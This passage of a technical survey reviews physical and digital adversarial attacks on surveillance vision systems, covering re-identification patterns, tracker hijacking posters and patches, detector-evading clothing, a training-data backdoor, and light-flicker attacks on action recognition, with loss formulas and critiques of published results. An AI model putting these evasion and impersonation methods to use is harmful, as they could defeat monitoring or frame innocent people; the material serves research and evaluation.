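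Rank-1 accuracy depends only on the first image returned, while mean average precision (mAP) depends on the positions of all the correct images. Average precision means something different here than in detection tests. For each search, testers divide the number of correct images found so far by the rank of each correct image, then average the results. If the correct images come 1st and 4th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. If an attack pushes them down to 5th and 10th, it is (1/5 + 2/10) ÷ 2 = 0.20. The mAP is the mean over all searches. In impersonation tests, the correct images are those of the imitated person, so high figures mean the attack worked.

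### How advPattern separates the cameras

A distinctive print worn in front of every camera would normally make it easier for a re-identification model to match images of the same person. *advPattern* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), the first physical attack on deep re-identification models, got around this by exploiting the differences between cameras. Each camera records the print from a different angle, in different light and with slightly different colours. The attack searches for a pattern that turns these differences into large differences between the embeddings.

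In slightly simplified notation, their evasion pattern p minimises

E[ f(a, c) − β f(a, b) ] + κ L_tv(p)

Here a and b are images of the wearer from the same camera, and c is an image from a different camera. The software adds the pattern to all of them, and f is the similarity the model gives to a pair. Minimising the first term lowers the similarity between images from different cameras. The second term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the similarity between images from the same camera. L_tv is the total-variation penalty on fine detail, and β and κ are weights.

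The same-camera term helps the pattern work wherever the wearer stands. If all of one camera's images stay close together in embedding space, they can move away from the other cameras' images as a group. The pattern should therefore disrupt matching only between cameras, and it shouldn't cause a tracker that uses embeddings within one camera's view to lose the wearer.

For impersonation, the team maximised

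E[ f(a, t) + λ₁ f(a, b) − λ₂ f(a, c) ] − κ L_tv(p)

where t is an image of the person to imitate and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The new first term draws the wearer's images towards that person's, and the other terms work as before.

The attacker needs the model's parameters and photographs of the wearer from each surveillance camera's position. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used photographs taken at various distances and angles, added shifted and rescaled copies, and randomly changed the brightness or blurred the images while searching for a pattern. They shaped the pattern like a logo or graffiti so that it would pass as decoration. The pattern is tailored to one wearer, one set of cameras and one model, a much narrower aim than making a shirt that hides anybody from a detector.

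### What the printed clothing achieved

The team filmed 30 people on campus streets with three cameras and collected 10,800 cropped images. Five of them then wore printed patterns at 14 positions, roughly 4 to 10 m from one camera. Each search used an image of the wearer at one position, and the gallery included 12 images of the same person wearing the pattern, taken by other cameras. The team ran 100 searches for each position.

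They tested printed evasion on model A, trained both to compare pairs of images and to classify identities, and printed impersonation on model B, trained only to classify identities. The table separates these tests from those in which the team pasted the pattern into image files. The pasted-pattern results are for images not used to compute the pattern.

| Test | How the pattern was applied | Model | Rank-1 | mAP |
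|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matching, campus images | No pattern | A | 87.9% | 78.6% |
| Evasion | Edited images | A | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Evasion | Printed clothing | A | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| Impersonating someone from the campus set | Edited images | B | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Impersonating someone from a public dataset | Edited images | B | 68.7% | 51.9% |
| Impersonation | Printed clothing | B | 47.1% | 67.9% |

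The best-known result, which Guesmi and colleagues repeat in their survey, is a fall in rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%. The 27.1% comes from a test of printed clothing on five people at 14 positions, but the 87.9% comes from the whole campus dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report how far the pattern lowered accuracy at each position, and adding this drop back gives 100% every time. The fair comparison therefore starts from 100%, which makes the attack look stronger than starting from 87.9% does.

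The 27.1% also appears to be a slip. The 14 results average 25.7%, and the paper's text gives a drop of 62.2 points, which is exactly 87.9 minus 25.7. This difference is too small to matter. The sample size matters more, because every rank-1 result for a position is a multiple of 20%, as if each of the five wearers had either succeeded or failed there. The averages may therefore depend on about 70 outcomes rather than 1,400 independent searches.

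Success varied widely by position. The model ranked the wearer first in 80% of searches at a position 8.8 m away and about 38° to the side, but never at four other positions. The team attributes the poor results to distance and angle, but these explain only part of the variation, because the pattern worked better at the farthest position and at the one with the widest angle.

The printed pattern lowered the wearer's average similarity to their own images from 0.84 to 0.69, a much smaller drop than the pasted pattern's, from 0.88 to 0.48. The smaller drop was still enough because a ranking depends on the gap between the true match and the most similar stranger. A larger gallery contains more strangers who might score higher than the true match, so evasion would probably be easier in a city-wide search than in this test. Impersonation would probably be harder, since more strangers could outrank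 the chosen person.

The printed impersonation pattern made the chosen person the top match in 47.1% of searches, ranging from 0% at one position to 80% at four others. The mAP of 67.9% suggests that the chosen person's images usually ranked near the top even when another image came first. This is a strong result for such a specific error, but the attackers knew the model's parameters. The team left attacks on unknown models to future work.

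They also did not report a test with an ordinary print of the same size. Such a print might make matching easier by giving the model a distinctive feature to find in both images, or harder if it showed clearly in one camera's image but not in the other's. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the computed design.

### Why attacks on image files do not carry over to cloth

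Most research on attacking re-identification alters image files instead. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, changed each pixel of the gallery images by at most 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The simplest version of their metric attack takes one step:

x′ = x ± ε · sign(∂D/∂x)

D is the distance between the query and the stored image x, and ε is the largest change allowed. The plus sign increases the distance and produces evasion, while the minus sign reduces it and produces impersonation. In one pair of examples, the attack lowered a true match's similarity from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised a different person's from 0.120 to 0.803.

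The attack targets the distance between embeddings because re-identification systems search for people who were not in the training data. Developers often train the network to classify a fixed set of identities, then discard those classes and keep only the embedding. An attack that changes the predicted class can therefore leave the distances mostly intact. Bai and colleagues' attack on the classes lowered one model's mAP from 77.5% to 52.9%, while a many-step attack on the distance lowered it to 0.4%. The attack images did less damage to models that were not used to compute them. In the version that transferred best, images computed on that same model left five others with an mAP of 21 to 38%.

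Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, trained a network to add noise to each image. The loss rewards noise that makes a re-identification model rate images of different people as more similar and images of the same person as less similar. With changes of up to 16 per pixel, the noise cut the rank-1 accuracy of one leading model from 91.8% to 1.4%. Noise computed on that model also cut the rank-1 accuracy of three others from about 90% to between 15 and 32%.

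Some of their results seem encouraging for an attacker who wants to print a pattern. When they limited the noise to an eighth of the pixels, the software mostly selected pixels on the upper body, where a shirt print would be. Strong noise on a sixteenth of the pixels still reduced rank-1 accuracy to 8.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that controlling the number of pixels in this way could turn digital attacks into physical ones.

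It removes only one obstacle. A digital attacker can compute new noise for every image, whereas a wearer has to choose one print before knowing which images a search will compare. The digital attacker can also alter only the gallery or only the query, but a shirt appears in both. For a digital method to work on cloth, a single pattern would have to separate two images that both contain it. The pattern would also have to form printable areas on the garment rather than scattered pixels, survive folding and being photographed, and transfer to an unknown model. Changes of 5 levels would probably not survive, because printing and photographing undid many stronger changes in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

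Wang, Wang and colleagues say they also fooled a real-world system, but this was a commercial service that labels attributes in uploaded pictures. It failed to detect backpacks, which is a quite different error from failing to match a person across cameras.

In one test with strong noise, one kind of random noise at random places in the image cut rank-1 accuracy to 51.1%, while computed noise at selected places cut it to 39.7%. Much of the damage in that test therefore required no knowledge of the model, which is another reason to include an ordinary print as a control in clothing trials.

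### Few physical attacks since 2023

Physical attacks on re-identification have remained rare, although research on detection has produced many new garments. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes research on re-identification attacks and defences in general as relatively limited. Two 2024 designs extend physical attacks, one to matching between visible and infrared cameras and the other to the training data.

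Visible-infrared matching lets an operator search for someone filmed at night among images taken by day. Colour is of little use for this, so *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) attacks edges, which both kinds of camera record. The method trains one network to summarise the edges in a person's image and another to generate a clothing patch that makes those edges look different from the ones in the infrared image. It needs no access to the re-identification model.

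In digital tests, the patch lowered the rank-1 accuracy of four models from between 47.5% and 91.1% to less than 5%. A version made without the edge information lowered one model's accuracy only from 47.5% to 44.6%, so on that dataset the patch did not work merely by covering the clothes. However, these tests altered only the visible image, which avoided the difficulty of having the same print on both sides.

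For the physical test, Su and colleagues made camouflage-style clothes for three people and searched for them among 20 identities. Without the clothes, the model ranked the right person first in 70 to 85% of searches and in the top five every time. With the clothes, it never ranked the right person first, and ranked them in the top five in only 5 to 15% of searches. Choosing an identity at random would be right 5% of the time, so the model could no longer usefully match these people. But the study tested only one model, 20 times per person, and did not compare the clothes with ordinary patterned ones. That comparison matters especially here because printed colours largely disappear in infrared images. Any bold print could appear patterned in one camera's images and plain in the other's, which would make matching harder even if the print had not been optimised to fool the model.

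Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPhysBA*, planted a backdoor instead. They used an image generator to add a particular bag to some of a re-identification model's training pictures. The trained model works normally until someone carries a real bag of that kind, which triggers evasion or impersonation. The bag can look completely ordinary. The difficulty for the attacker comes earlier, in getting the altered pictures into the training data before the operator installs the model.

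In tests with real bags, the backdoor succeeded in 69 to 94% of cases across six models and two training sets. Only two of the 12 physical results are above 90%, although Sun and colleagues summarise both their digital and physical results that way. The models without a backdoor also struggled with the real-world images. When trained on one of the datasets, they placed the right person in the top ten in only 15 to 61% of searches, compared with 6 to 17% for the models with the backdoor. A failure to find the right person is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor worked than a match with the chosen target would be.

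Physical attacks on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, have been tested even less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) calls attacks that present physical objects to these systems "relatively unexplored". The attacks that *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021) describes use generated images, and *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (2020) alters a few frames in a sequence of silhouettes. *GaitProtector* (2026) also works on digital silhouettes.

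Many gait recognisers reduce each frame to a white figure on a black background, so a print on clothing inside the outline disappears before the image reaches the model. Digital attacks can exploit faint grey values that remain in the silhouettes. *GaitProtector* includes a test that turns every pixel back to black or white, which removes such changes. Clothing could still affect gait recognition by changing the body's outline or the wearer's movements, but so would a long coat, and that would be disguise rather than a computed attack. A print could also disrupt the earlier step that separates the person from the background, though none of these works tested one.

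### Compared with a plain change of clothes

Changing clothes is a much simpler way to avoid a match than wearing a computed pattern. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* that re-identification is much harder when people change clothes, and that earlier models have trouble with it. Changing clothes requires no knowledge of the model or photographs from the cameras' positions, and it doesn't depend on a pattern made for one model also working on another.

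Wang, Zheng and colleagues excluded changing clothes from their study because they expected a change of appearance to attract the attention of human supervisors. This reason is not very convincing, since people take off coats when they go indoors, and a guard who watches one screen may never see both outfits. The team showed that their printed pattern can stop a match, but not that it works better than a different jacket. None of the studies of physical attacks described here makes that comparison.

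The pattern has an advantage over a single change of clothes. Suppose three cameras film the woman in turn and she takes off a red parka between the first and the second. The first image may no longer match the other two, but those two still match each other. To prevent that, she would have to change again before reaching the third camera. A pattern that worked between every pair of cameras would prevent all three matches while she wore the same outfit throughout. In advPattern's printed tests, though, the images often still matched at some positions.

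The larger advantage of a computed pattern over ordinary clothing is impersonation. The pattern can make the system match the wearer to a chosen person, whereas a new jacket makes the wearer resemble a stranger only by accident. Copying the chosen person's clothes might also work, but nobody has compared the two methods. The pattern doesn't require the wearer to look like the target to a human, but this also means that an operator who compares the two images can see that they show different people. In a digital attack by Bai and colleagues, a model searching for a woman returned images of men, an error that a quick human check would catch. The risk of a false accusation is therefore greatest where software acts on a match before anyone looks at the images.

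Newer models are designed to rely less on clothing. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022) penalizes a network during training when its features reveal which clothes a person is wearing. The network then has to use other cues in the image, presumably ones such as build, hair or posture. The method greatly improves matching on datasets in which people change outfits.

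Such a model should make a plain change of clothes less effective, so a computed pattern would have a larger advantage over it. The model might also weaken the pattern, since a printed shirt is clothing too, and should weaken impersonation most if the embedding barely depends on clothing. But the model is trained to ignore ordinary differences between outfits, and a pattern computed directly against it could still disturb the features it uses instead. The printed tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues and Su and colleagues did not include a model built for changed clothing, so there is no physical evidence on which effect would be stronger.

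## Broken and diverted tracks

Software can also lose a person, or confuse them with someone else, within a single camera's view. Even if the detector draws a box around the woman in the car park in nearly every frame, the tracker can still split her path into pieces or attach it to somebody else. Which attacks work depends largely on whether the tracker follows one marked target or everyone in view.

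### Following one target or everybody

Single-object trackers need no detector once someone has marked the target. They store a picture of it, called a template, and look for the best match near its last known position. GOTURN, an early neural-network tracker, crops an area around the target's last box, twice the box's width and height, from both the previous frame and the current one. It then estimates the new box from the two crops. A Siamese tracker runs the template and the search area through the same network and looks for where their features match best.

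Tracking by detection follows everyone the detector finds. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. For each existing track, a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating motion, predicts where the person's next box should be. The tracker measures how well each prediction fits each new box, by overlap and often by embedding. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the best total fit. An unmatched box can start a new track. The tracker moves unmatched tracks to a pool of lost tracks and deletes any that stay unmatched for a set period, such as 30 frames. A person who returns after that gets a new identity number.

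Suppose the woman's track has number 14. The table shows four ways in which it can fail.

| Failure | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track | The tracker stops finding her and eventually deletes number 14 | A path that ends in the middle of the car park |
| Fragmented track | The tracker loses and finds her several times | A path with gaps |
| Identity switch | She receives number 22, or number 14 passes to a passer-by | One person's path split in two, or two people's paths joined |
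| Hijacked track | Number 14 stays active, but an attacker has drawn its box onto something else | An unbroken path that is no longer hers |

A hijacked track is probably the hardest of these for an operator to notice, because the path has no gap. A single-object tracker follows only one target and has no identity numbers to mix up, so attackers mostly try to make it lose the target or follow something else.

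### A poster that draws the box away

In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) presented what they believed was the first attack of this kind on a tracker. They used full access to the weights of the GOTURN tracker to compute a poster to hang in the background. When a tracked person walks past the poster, the tracker's box stays on it instead of following the person. The person can wear anything but has to pass close to the poster, because GOTURN searches only around its last box.

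One bad frame rarely defeats a tracker, because it may find the person again in the next. Wiyatno and Xu therefore scored each poster over a whole walk. They measured the average overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the person in front of an ordinary poster, then subtracted the average in front of the adversarial one. If the overlap fell from 0.8 to 0.3, for example, the score would be 0.5. At scores around 0.2, the box fit the person less well in front of the poster, but the tracker recovered afterwards. Above 0.4, the tracker consistently lost the person.

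The team compared several losses. The simplest rewarded any error in the box, while others rewarded a particular wrong position or a change in the box's size. Rewarding smaller boxes worked best. An example poster made this way scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for rewarding any error and 0.34 for rewarding larger boxes. GOTURN bases the size of its next search area on the previous box, which helps explain the difference. If the box shrinks to half its width and height, the next search area is only a quarter as large, and the person can soon walk out of it. A box that grows still contains the person, so the tracker can recover.

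For the physical test, Wiyatno and Xu showed their posters on a 50-inch television indoors and filmed people with a small drone's camera. With the drone stationary, the tracker locked onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs, or 71%. When the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person, the tracker locked onto the poster in only 6 of 18 runs. The drone's momentum often carried it along with the person, which brought the person back into the tracker's search area. Motion blur and reflections, which the simulation left out, probably weakened the posters too.

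Most surveillance cameras are fixed, so the 71% is the more relevant figure, but the conditions favoured the attack. The lighting was constant, and the team corrected the camera's colours to match the simulation. They had also trained the tracker themselves, partly on simulated scenes and partly on real footage of only two people. They suspect that the most effective parts of the posters resembled simulated people, in which case a tracker trained on more varied real footage might resist them better. The experiment shows that a poster can hijack a tracker, but gives little idea of how often this would work against a current one.

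The simulated outdoor posters measured 2.6 by 2 m, and halving their size made the attack fail. Varying the background or the target's appearance during the search made little difference.

Later work attacked Siamese trackers. In 2021, Ding and colleagues developed universal textures, which are not tied to one target or video. AttrackZone (2022) uses projected light instead of a printed texture. Because a projection can move, it could in principle lead the tracker's box along a chosen path, which a poster cannot do. But like other light-based attacks, it would fade in bright surroundings.

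### Swapped numbers in edited video

Attacks on multi-person trackers began with edited image files. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) studied the cameras of self-driving cars, where the tracker accepts only detections that stay consistent over several frames. It found that attacks that hid an object from the detector therefore needed a success rate above 98% to affect the tracking results. The paper's own attack briefly moves the detected box in a false direction. The Kalman filter then predicts the next position from the wrong velocity, and the real object may no longer match its track.

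Lin and colleagues looked for a better moment to attack pedestrian trackers and chose the one when two people cross. Their software adds faint noise to a few frames, which makes each person's embedding resemble the other person's track. In simplified notation, it minimises

L = Σ [ s(a_own, f) − s(a_other, f) ]

where the sum covers the two people, f is a person's embedding in the current frame, a_own and a_other are the appearances stored for that person's track and for the other one, and s is cosine similarity. A second loss moves the centre of each detected box towards the place where the tracker expects the other person.

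The swap can last long after the noise stops because many trackers keep updating the stored appearance:

a_new = α · a_old + (1 − α) · f

The tracker updates its stored appearance of a person at each frame to follow ordinary changes, such as a turn of the body. If it starts following the wrong person, the stored appearance gradually adapts and matches that person better with every frame. If α, the weight kept on the stored appearance at each update, were 0.9, ten frames of following the wrong person would reduce the weight of the original appearance to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

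Lin and colleagues compared the swap with hiding one of the two people from the detector. They limited both attacks to 20 frames and counted an attack as successful if the person's later boxes no longer joined the original track. The table gives the success rates on three standard sets of pedestrian videos, of which MOT20 is the most crowded.

| Tracker | Video set | Hiding one person | Swapping two people |
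|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 2DMOT15 | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| FairMOT | MOT17 | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| FairMOT | MOT20 | 84.0% | 96.5% |
| ByteTrack | 2DMOT15 | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| ByteTrack | MOT17 | 70.4% | 91.1% |
| ByteTrack | MOT20 | 61.9% | 94.8% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 95%, but only one of the six results for the swap is that high. The swap took about four frames on average, and hiding took six to eight.

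For clothing attacks, the results for hiding are more interesting. These trackers typically keep a lost person's track for 30 frames, yet hiding someone for at most 20 frames broke the track in 62 to 93% of cases, probably because another person was always close by and could take it over. Lin and colleagues attacked only when two people overlapped noticeably, which happened at some point to about 80% of the people in most videos. A short detector failure can therefore do lasting damage to a track if it happens during such an overlap. Someone wearing an adversarial shirt cannot time the failure, but has the shirt on whenever they cross paths with another person.

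*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to cause identity switches that does not depend on a second person. The attack software removes a person's real box and puts several false ones around it. Suppose it replaces the woman's box with four false ones in one frame. The tracker gives her number, 14, to the false box nearest her predicted position and new numbers, say 22, 23 and 24, to the others. In the next frame, which the attacker leaves alone, her real box returns. If it overlaps number 24's last box by 0.6 and number 14's by 0.4, the tracker labels her number 24.

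This example ignores the waiting period that many trackers impose on new tracks. The researchers altered three frames instead of one when they attacked ByteTrack. They needed access to the detector but not to the part of the tracker that links boxes over time. The published code for *F&F Attack* comes with reported success rates of 75% and 95% in different tests.

*BankTweak* reports that operators can easily counter these earlier attacks by adjusting the tracker's distance settings, which limit how far a box may lie from its expected position. Its attack leaves the boxes in place and puts altered embeddings into the tracker's memory of each person's appearance. The paper claims results up to 11.8 times better than those of earlier attacks.

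All of these methods edit video files, and their changes are hard to print for the same reasons as those made by the digital attacks on re-identification. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, changed each pixel by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their noise also disappeared after three frames, which a printed pattern cannot do.

### A printed patch that takes over a number

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe *PapMOT* as the first physical attack on multi-person tracking. It uses false boxes, much as Zhou and colleagues do, but produces them with a printed patch. The detector mistakes the patch for a person and draws a box that largely overlaps the wearer's own. The tracker may then give the wearer's number to the patch and a new number to the wearer.

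To achieve this, the team added a third term to the usual detection and smoothness losses:

L_box = average( w/W + h/H ) + 1 − average IoU(P, T)

Here w and h are the width and height of the wearer's predicted box, W and H are those of the frame, P is the patch's box and T is the wearer's. The first part makes the wearer's box smaller, and the second makes the two boxes overlap more.

The digital tests show how different this aim is from hiding. The table gives two of the team's measures for ByteTrack on the MOT17 videos. The damage score is the average fall in two standard tracking scores, divided by the share of boxes under attack. The identity score is the number of identity switches as a percentage of a maximum that depends on the lengths of the video and the attack.

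| Attack | Damage score | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues (2019) | 61.4 | 7.4 |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 42.2 | 6.0 |
| Tracklet-Switch | 21.0 | 42.3 |
| PapMOT without the box loss | 61.3 | 7.2 |
| PapMOT without the detection loss | 21.9 | 52.6 |
| Complete PapMOT | 94.6 | 79.5 |

The two patches designed against detectors did a lot of damage but rarely changed a person's ID number. Without its box loss, PapMOT performed almost exactly like the 2019 patch. The test favoured the attack, though, because half of all boxes were under attack and the team had computed the patch from MOT17 videos. On the MOT20 videos, which the team had not used to compute the patch, the identity score against ByteTrack was 53.9, below the 64.2 of Tracklet-Switch.

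Long and colleagues then printed patches on boards 50 cm wide and filmed three scenes. They had computed the patches on FairMOT and tested them on ByteTrack, so the attack also had to transfer between trackers. In the first scene, a person walked alone with the board, and the tracker gave them a new number within 30 frames. In the second, someone carrying the board passed in front of another person, and the tracker gave the carrier two numbers. In the third, the board stood still and the tracker detected it as a person, so a pedestrian who walked behind it changed from number 2 to number 1. White, black and photographic boards of the same size did not change anyone's number, which is a good control for the effect of covering the body.

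However, these are demonstrations without a physical success rate. The three patches worked only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 m, and generally only when they faced the camera to within about 15°. A camera mounted 5 m up would be too far from most people for the patches to work. The attack also leaves an extra "person" on the screen, so it does not prevent an alarm that reacts to people.

As of 2026, Dela Cruz and colleagues still find fewer attacks on multi-person tracking than on detection. They call for more work on physical attacks that cause lasting identity errors. The PapMOT demonstrations do not establish that its attacks cause such errors.

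### How missed frames add up

Clothing designed to fool the detector rarely hides its wearer in every frame. The system's rule for handling the remaining detections determines how much they help the tracker.

Suppose the camera records 25 frames a second and the detector has a 90% chance of missing the wearer in each frame, independently of the others. The chance that it misses the wearer for a whole second is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. An alarm that reacts to a single detection would therefore go off within a second about 93% of the time.

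If the system starts a track only after three detections in a row, the same clothing that almost always fails to prevent an alarm will almost always prevent a track from starting within one second. The probability of a detection in all of any three given frames is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A second of video has 23 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of a track starting is at most 2.3%, or about 2% after allowing for overlapping runs.

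A third case is a person who already has a track. If the tracker retains a lost track for 30 frames, a single detection in that time may be enough to continue it. The table applies the same assumptions to three miss rates.

| Frames missed | A full second unseen | Three detections in a row within a second | Average time until 30 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.08% | 25% | 15 minutes |
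| 90% | 7% | 2% | 9 seconds |
| 98% | 60% | 0.02% | 1.7 seconds |

At a miss rate of 75%, close to the physical result for AdvSerial, an existing track would last far longer than most people stay in view. At 90%, it would last about 9 seconds on average, and the system would then need about 44 seconds on average to start a new one. A person who walks into view already wearing the clothing is therefore much better hidden than someone the system was already tracking. The last row also makes the 98% threshold in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* plausible for trackers with a long memory, because existing tracks disappear quickly only at very high miss rates.

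These times are probably too long, because they are correct only if the tracker connects every isolated detection to the right track. After 20 missed frames, the predicted position may be far from the person, especially if the person has turned.

The larger error is assuming that frames are independent. Consecutive frames are a twenty-fifth of a second apart, so the lighting and the wearer's pose, distance and angle to the camera hardly change between them. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. But if the wearer turns so that an arm covers the print, the detector may find them in every frame until the arm moves away.

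In posture tests by Huang and colleagues, YOLOv5n detected a person wearing AdvSerial in about 9% of cases when the person stood still and about 36% when they walked. If someone stood half of the time and walked the other half, and the frames within each posture were independent, about 5% of all seconds would pass without a detection, nearly all of them while the person stood. If the detector had the same average rate in every frame regardless of posture, the figure would be 0.2%.

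When misses cluster, so do detections. In this example, three detections in a row would occur in just over a quarter of all seconds, compared with under a fifth if posture made no difference. Correlated misses can therefore help the wearer escape an existing track but also make it easier for the system to start a new one. Most studies of clothing report the average miss rate, which cannot show which effect is larger.

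### Four trackers and the same clothing

Huang and colleagues directly tested how clothing designed to cause long runs of missed detections affects tracking. They ran four trackers, three of which use a detector, under AdvSerial, the older AdvReal and no attack. The footage was most likely simulated, because they report the tracker results right after a test at a simulated road junction and name no other footage.

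| Tracker | Success rate without an attack | With AdvReal | With AdvSerial | Longest loss without an attack | Longest loss with AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 28.62% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 61.47% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 36.92% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

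The success rate appears to be the share of frames in which the tracker did not follow the person. All four rates without an attack, and all the rates for QDTrack and SiamRPN++, match whole numbers of frames out of 130. This would fit clips of 130 frames, or about 5 seconds. The increase for SiamRPN++ would then be two frames.

DeepSORT links boxes by predicted motion and by embedding. Both need a box from the detector, so DeepSORT has nothing to link during a long run of misses. Its longest loss was 74 frames, which is about 3 seconds at 25 frames a second and well beyond a 30-frame memory. A success rate of 57% over 130 frames is also about 74 frames, which suggests that DeepSORT lost the person in a single long stretch.

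ByteTrack should cope better with weak detections. It first matches high-scoring boxes, then tries to continue the remaining tracks with low-scoring boxes that other trackers would discard. This helps when blur or an obstacle lowers a person's score. Huang and colleagues attribute its failure to AdvSerial pushing scores below even the minimum for the second round. That may be true in simulation, but in their physical tests the wearer's confidence still averaged 39%. Many of those boxes might be good enough for the second round, so the 89% could fall considerably on real footage. The explanation also doesn't account for ByteTrack doing worse than DeepSORT. If the two systems used different detectors, that could be the reason.

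The losses of 47 and 74 frames are much longer than YOLOv2's runs of at most about 29 misses in the team's simulated detection test. Longer losses would be expected if a tracker needs several detections to recover, because one isolated detection ends a run of misses without restarting the track. A difference between detectors could also contribute.

Fragmentation alone is a poor measure of an attack because it counts how often a track breaks but not how long the person is lost. On DeepSORT, AdvReal broke the track 22.4 times on average and AdvSerial only 5.3 times, but AdvSerial's longest loss was 74 frames, compared with 39 for AdvReal. Identity switches rose from an average of 1.0 without an attack to 1.8 on DeepSORT and 2.1 on ByteTrack with AdvSerial, so the trackers sometimes assigned people a new ID when they reappeared.

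QDTrack resisted AdvSerial much better. It learns to compare the appearance of many regions across frames, and Huang and colleagues believe that using earlier frames partly makes up for missed detections. Its longest loss stayed at 13 frames, about half a second, and it made no additional identity switches. Good matching can reconnect a person after a short gap, but it cannot supply boxes that the detector never produced. A detector that AdvSerial fools less often would also reduce tracking losses, and patterns computed on YOLO detectors mostly failed against Faster R-CNN in the same study's transfer test. The team's explanation does not cover why AdvReal harmed QDTrack more than AdvSerial did.

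SiamRPN++ is a Siamese tracker, so it stores the adversarial print in its template as part of the person's appearance. A conspicuous pattern might even make the person easier to follow. Hiding from the detector therefore does not defeat this kind of tracker. But if the surveillance system relies on a detector to mark the target initially, a wearer whom the detector misses may never be tracked.

The result also does not make SiamRPN++ safe from attacks on its weak point, the area in which it searches for the target. Lin and colleagues describe digital noise that makes targets invisible to trackers of this family by disturbing that area. This attack must alter every frame, whereas a poster or projection beside the person's path could disturb the same area without editing the video.

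## Misread actions

A tracker can follow the woman across the car park without interruption and still not show whether she is unlocking her own car or forcing the door of someone else's. Action recognition is meant to distinguish the two by movement. One common design processes a whole clip, using filters that slide across time as well as across the picture. I3D, whose architecture many other models build on, processes 90 frames at once, or 3.6 seconds at 25 frames a second.

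Another design represents the person as a moving skeleton. A pose estimator locates joints such as elbows and knees in each frame, and a second network labels the action from how these joints move. The second network receives no image of the clothing or background, so a printed shirt can change the label only by making the pose estimator misplace a joint or miss the person.

Anomaly detection flags unusual events without naming them. *FrameShield* (2025) describes the task as giving every frame an anomaly score, with high scores indicating when something abnormal happened. Running might score high in a car park where people normally walk, but the model would not label it as running.

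### A wrong label or no label

Software misreads an action when it analyses the movement and gives it the wrong label. If a skeleton-based system never detects the woman, it has no joints to analyse and produces no label for her. This is a detection failure, so better training of the action recogniser would not fix it. If the system misses her in only some frames, the recogniser receives a skeleton with gaps, which may cause it to misread her action.

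*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) measured part of this mixture in a digital attack. The attack software added noise to sports videos, queried the pose estimator up to 902 times per frame and kept the noise that moved the skeleton furthest. An action recogniser then classified the skeletons, and the table shows how often it gave the right label.

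| Pose estimator | No noise | Random noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The drops are modest, and with the two YOLO-Pose models, random noise accounts for roughly half of them. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 depend on a separate person detector, which the noise also disrupted. With ResNet-50, the detector lost the person about 16 times per video, up from 5. When the researchers gave the pose estimator boxes from the clean video, the damage to the skeleton shrank by 59% for ResNet-50 and 43% for MobileNetV2, so much of that damage came from disrupted detection. This comparison covers only the skeletons, so it does not show how many of the wrong labels came from missed people.

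Clothing that defeats a person detector should cause the same kind of failure in skeleton-based systems, but not in whole-clip recognisers.

### One colour shift per frame

The best-known physical attack on action recognition changes the light in the room. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) shifted the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount and varied the shift between frames. One frame might become slightly redder and the next slightly darker. To attack the I3D model, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, three colour values for each of 90 frames, whereas changing every pixel separately would require more than 13 million.

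The search minimises

average ℓ( F(X + δ), y ) + λ ( β₁ D₁ + β₂ D₂ )

X is a training clip, y is its correct label, δ is the series of colour shifts, and F is the model, which gives each label a probability. D₁ and D₂ penalise visible flicker, and λ, β₁ and β₂ are weights.

The adversarial loss ℓ depends on the gap

g = p_correct − p_wrong + m

where p_wrong is the probability of the most likely wrong label and m is a safety margin, 0.05 in one example. The loss equals g when g is larger than m, shrinks to g²/m between m and 0, and is 0 below that. If the model gives "ironing" 0.70 and "drawing" 0.10, g and the loss are both 0.65. Once "drawing" leads by 0.42 to 0.40, g is 0.03 and the loss only 0.018. At a lead of 0.05 the loss vanishes, and the search spends its remaining effort on making the flicker less visible.

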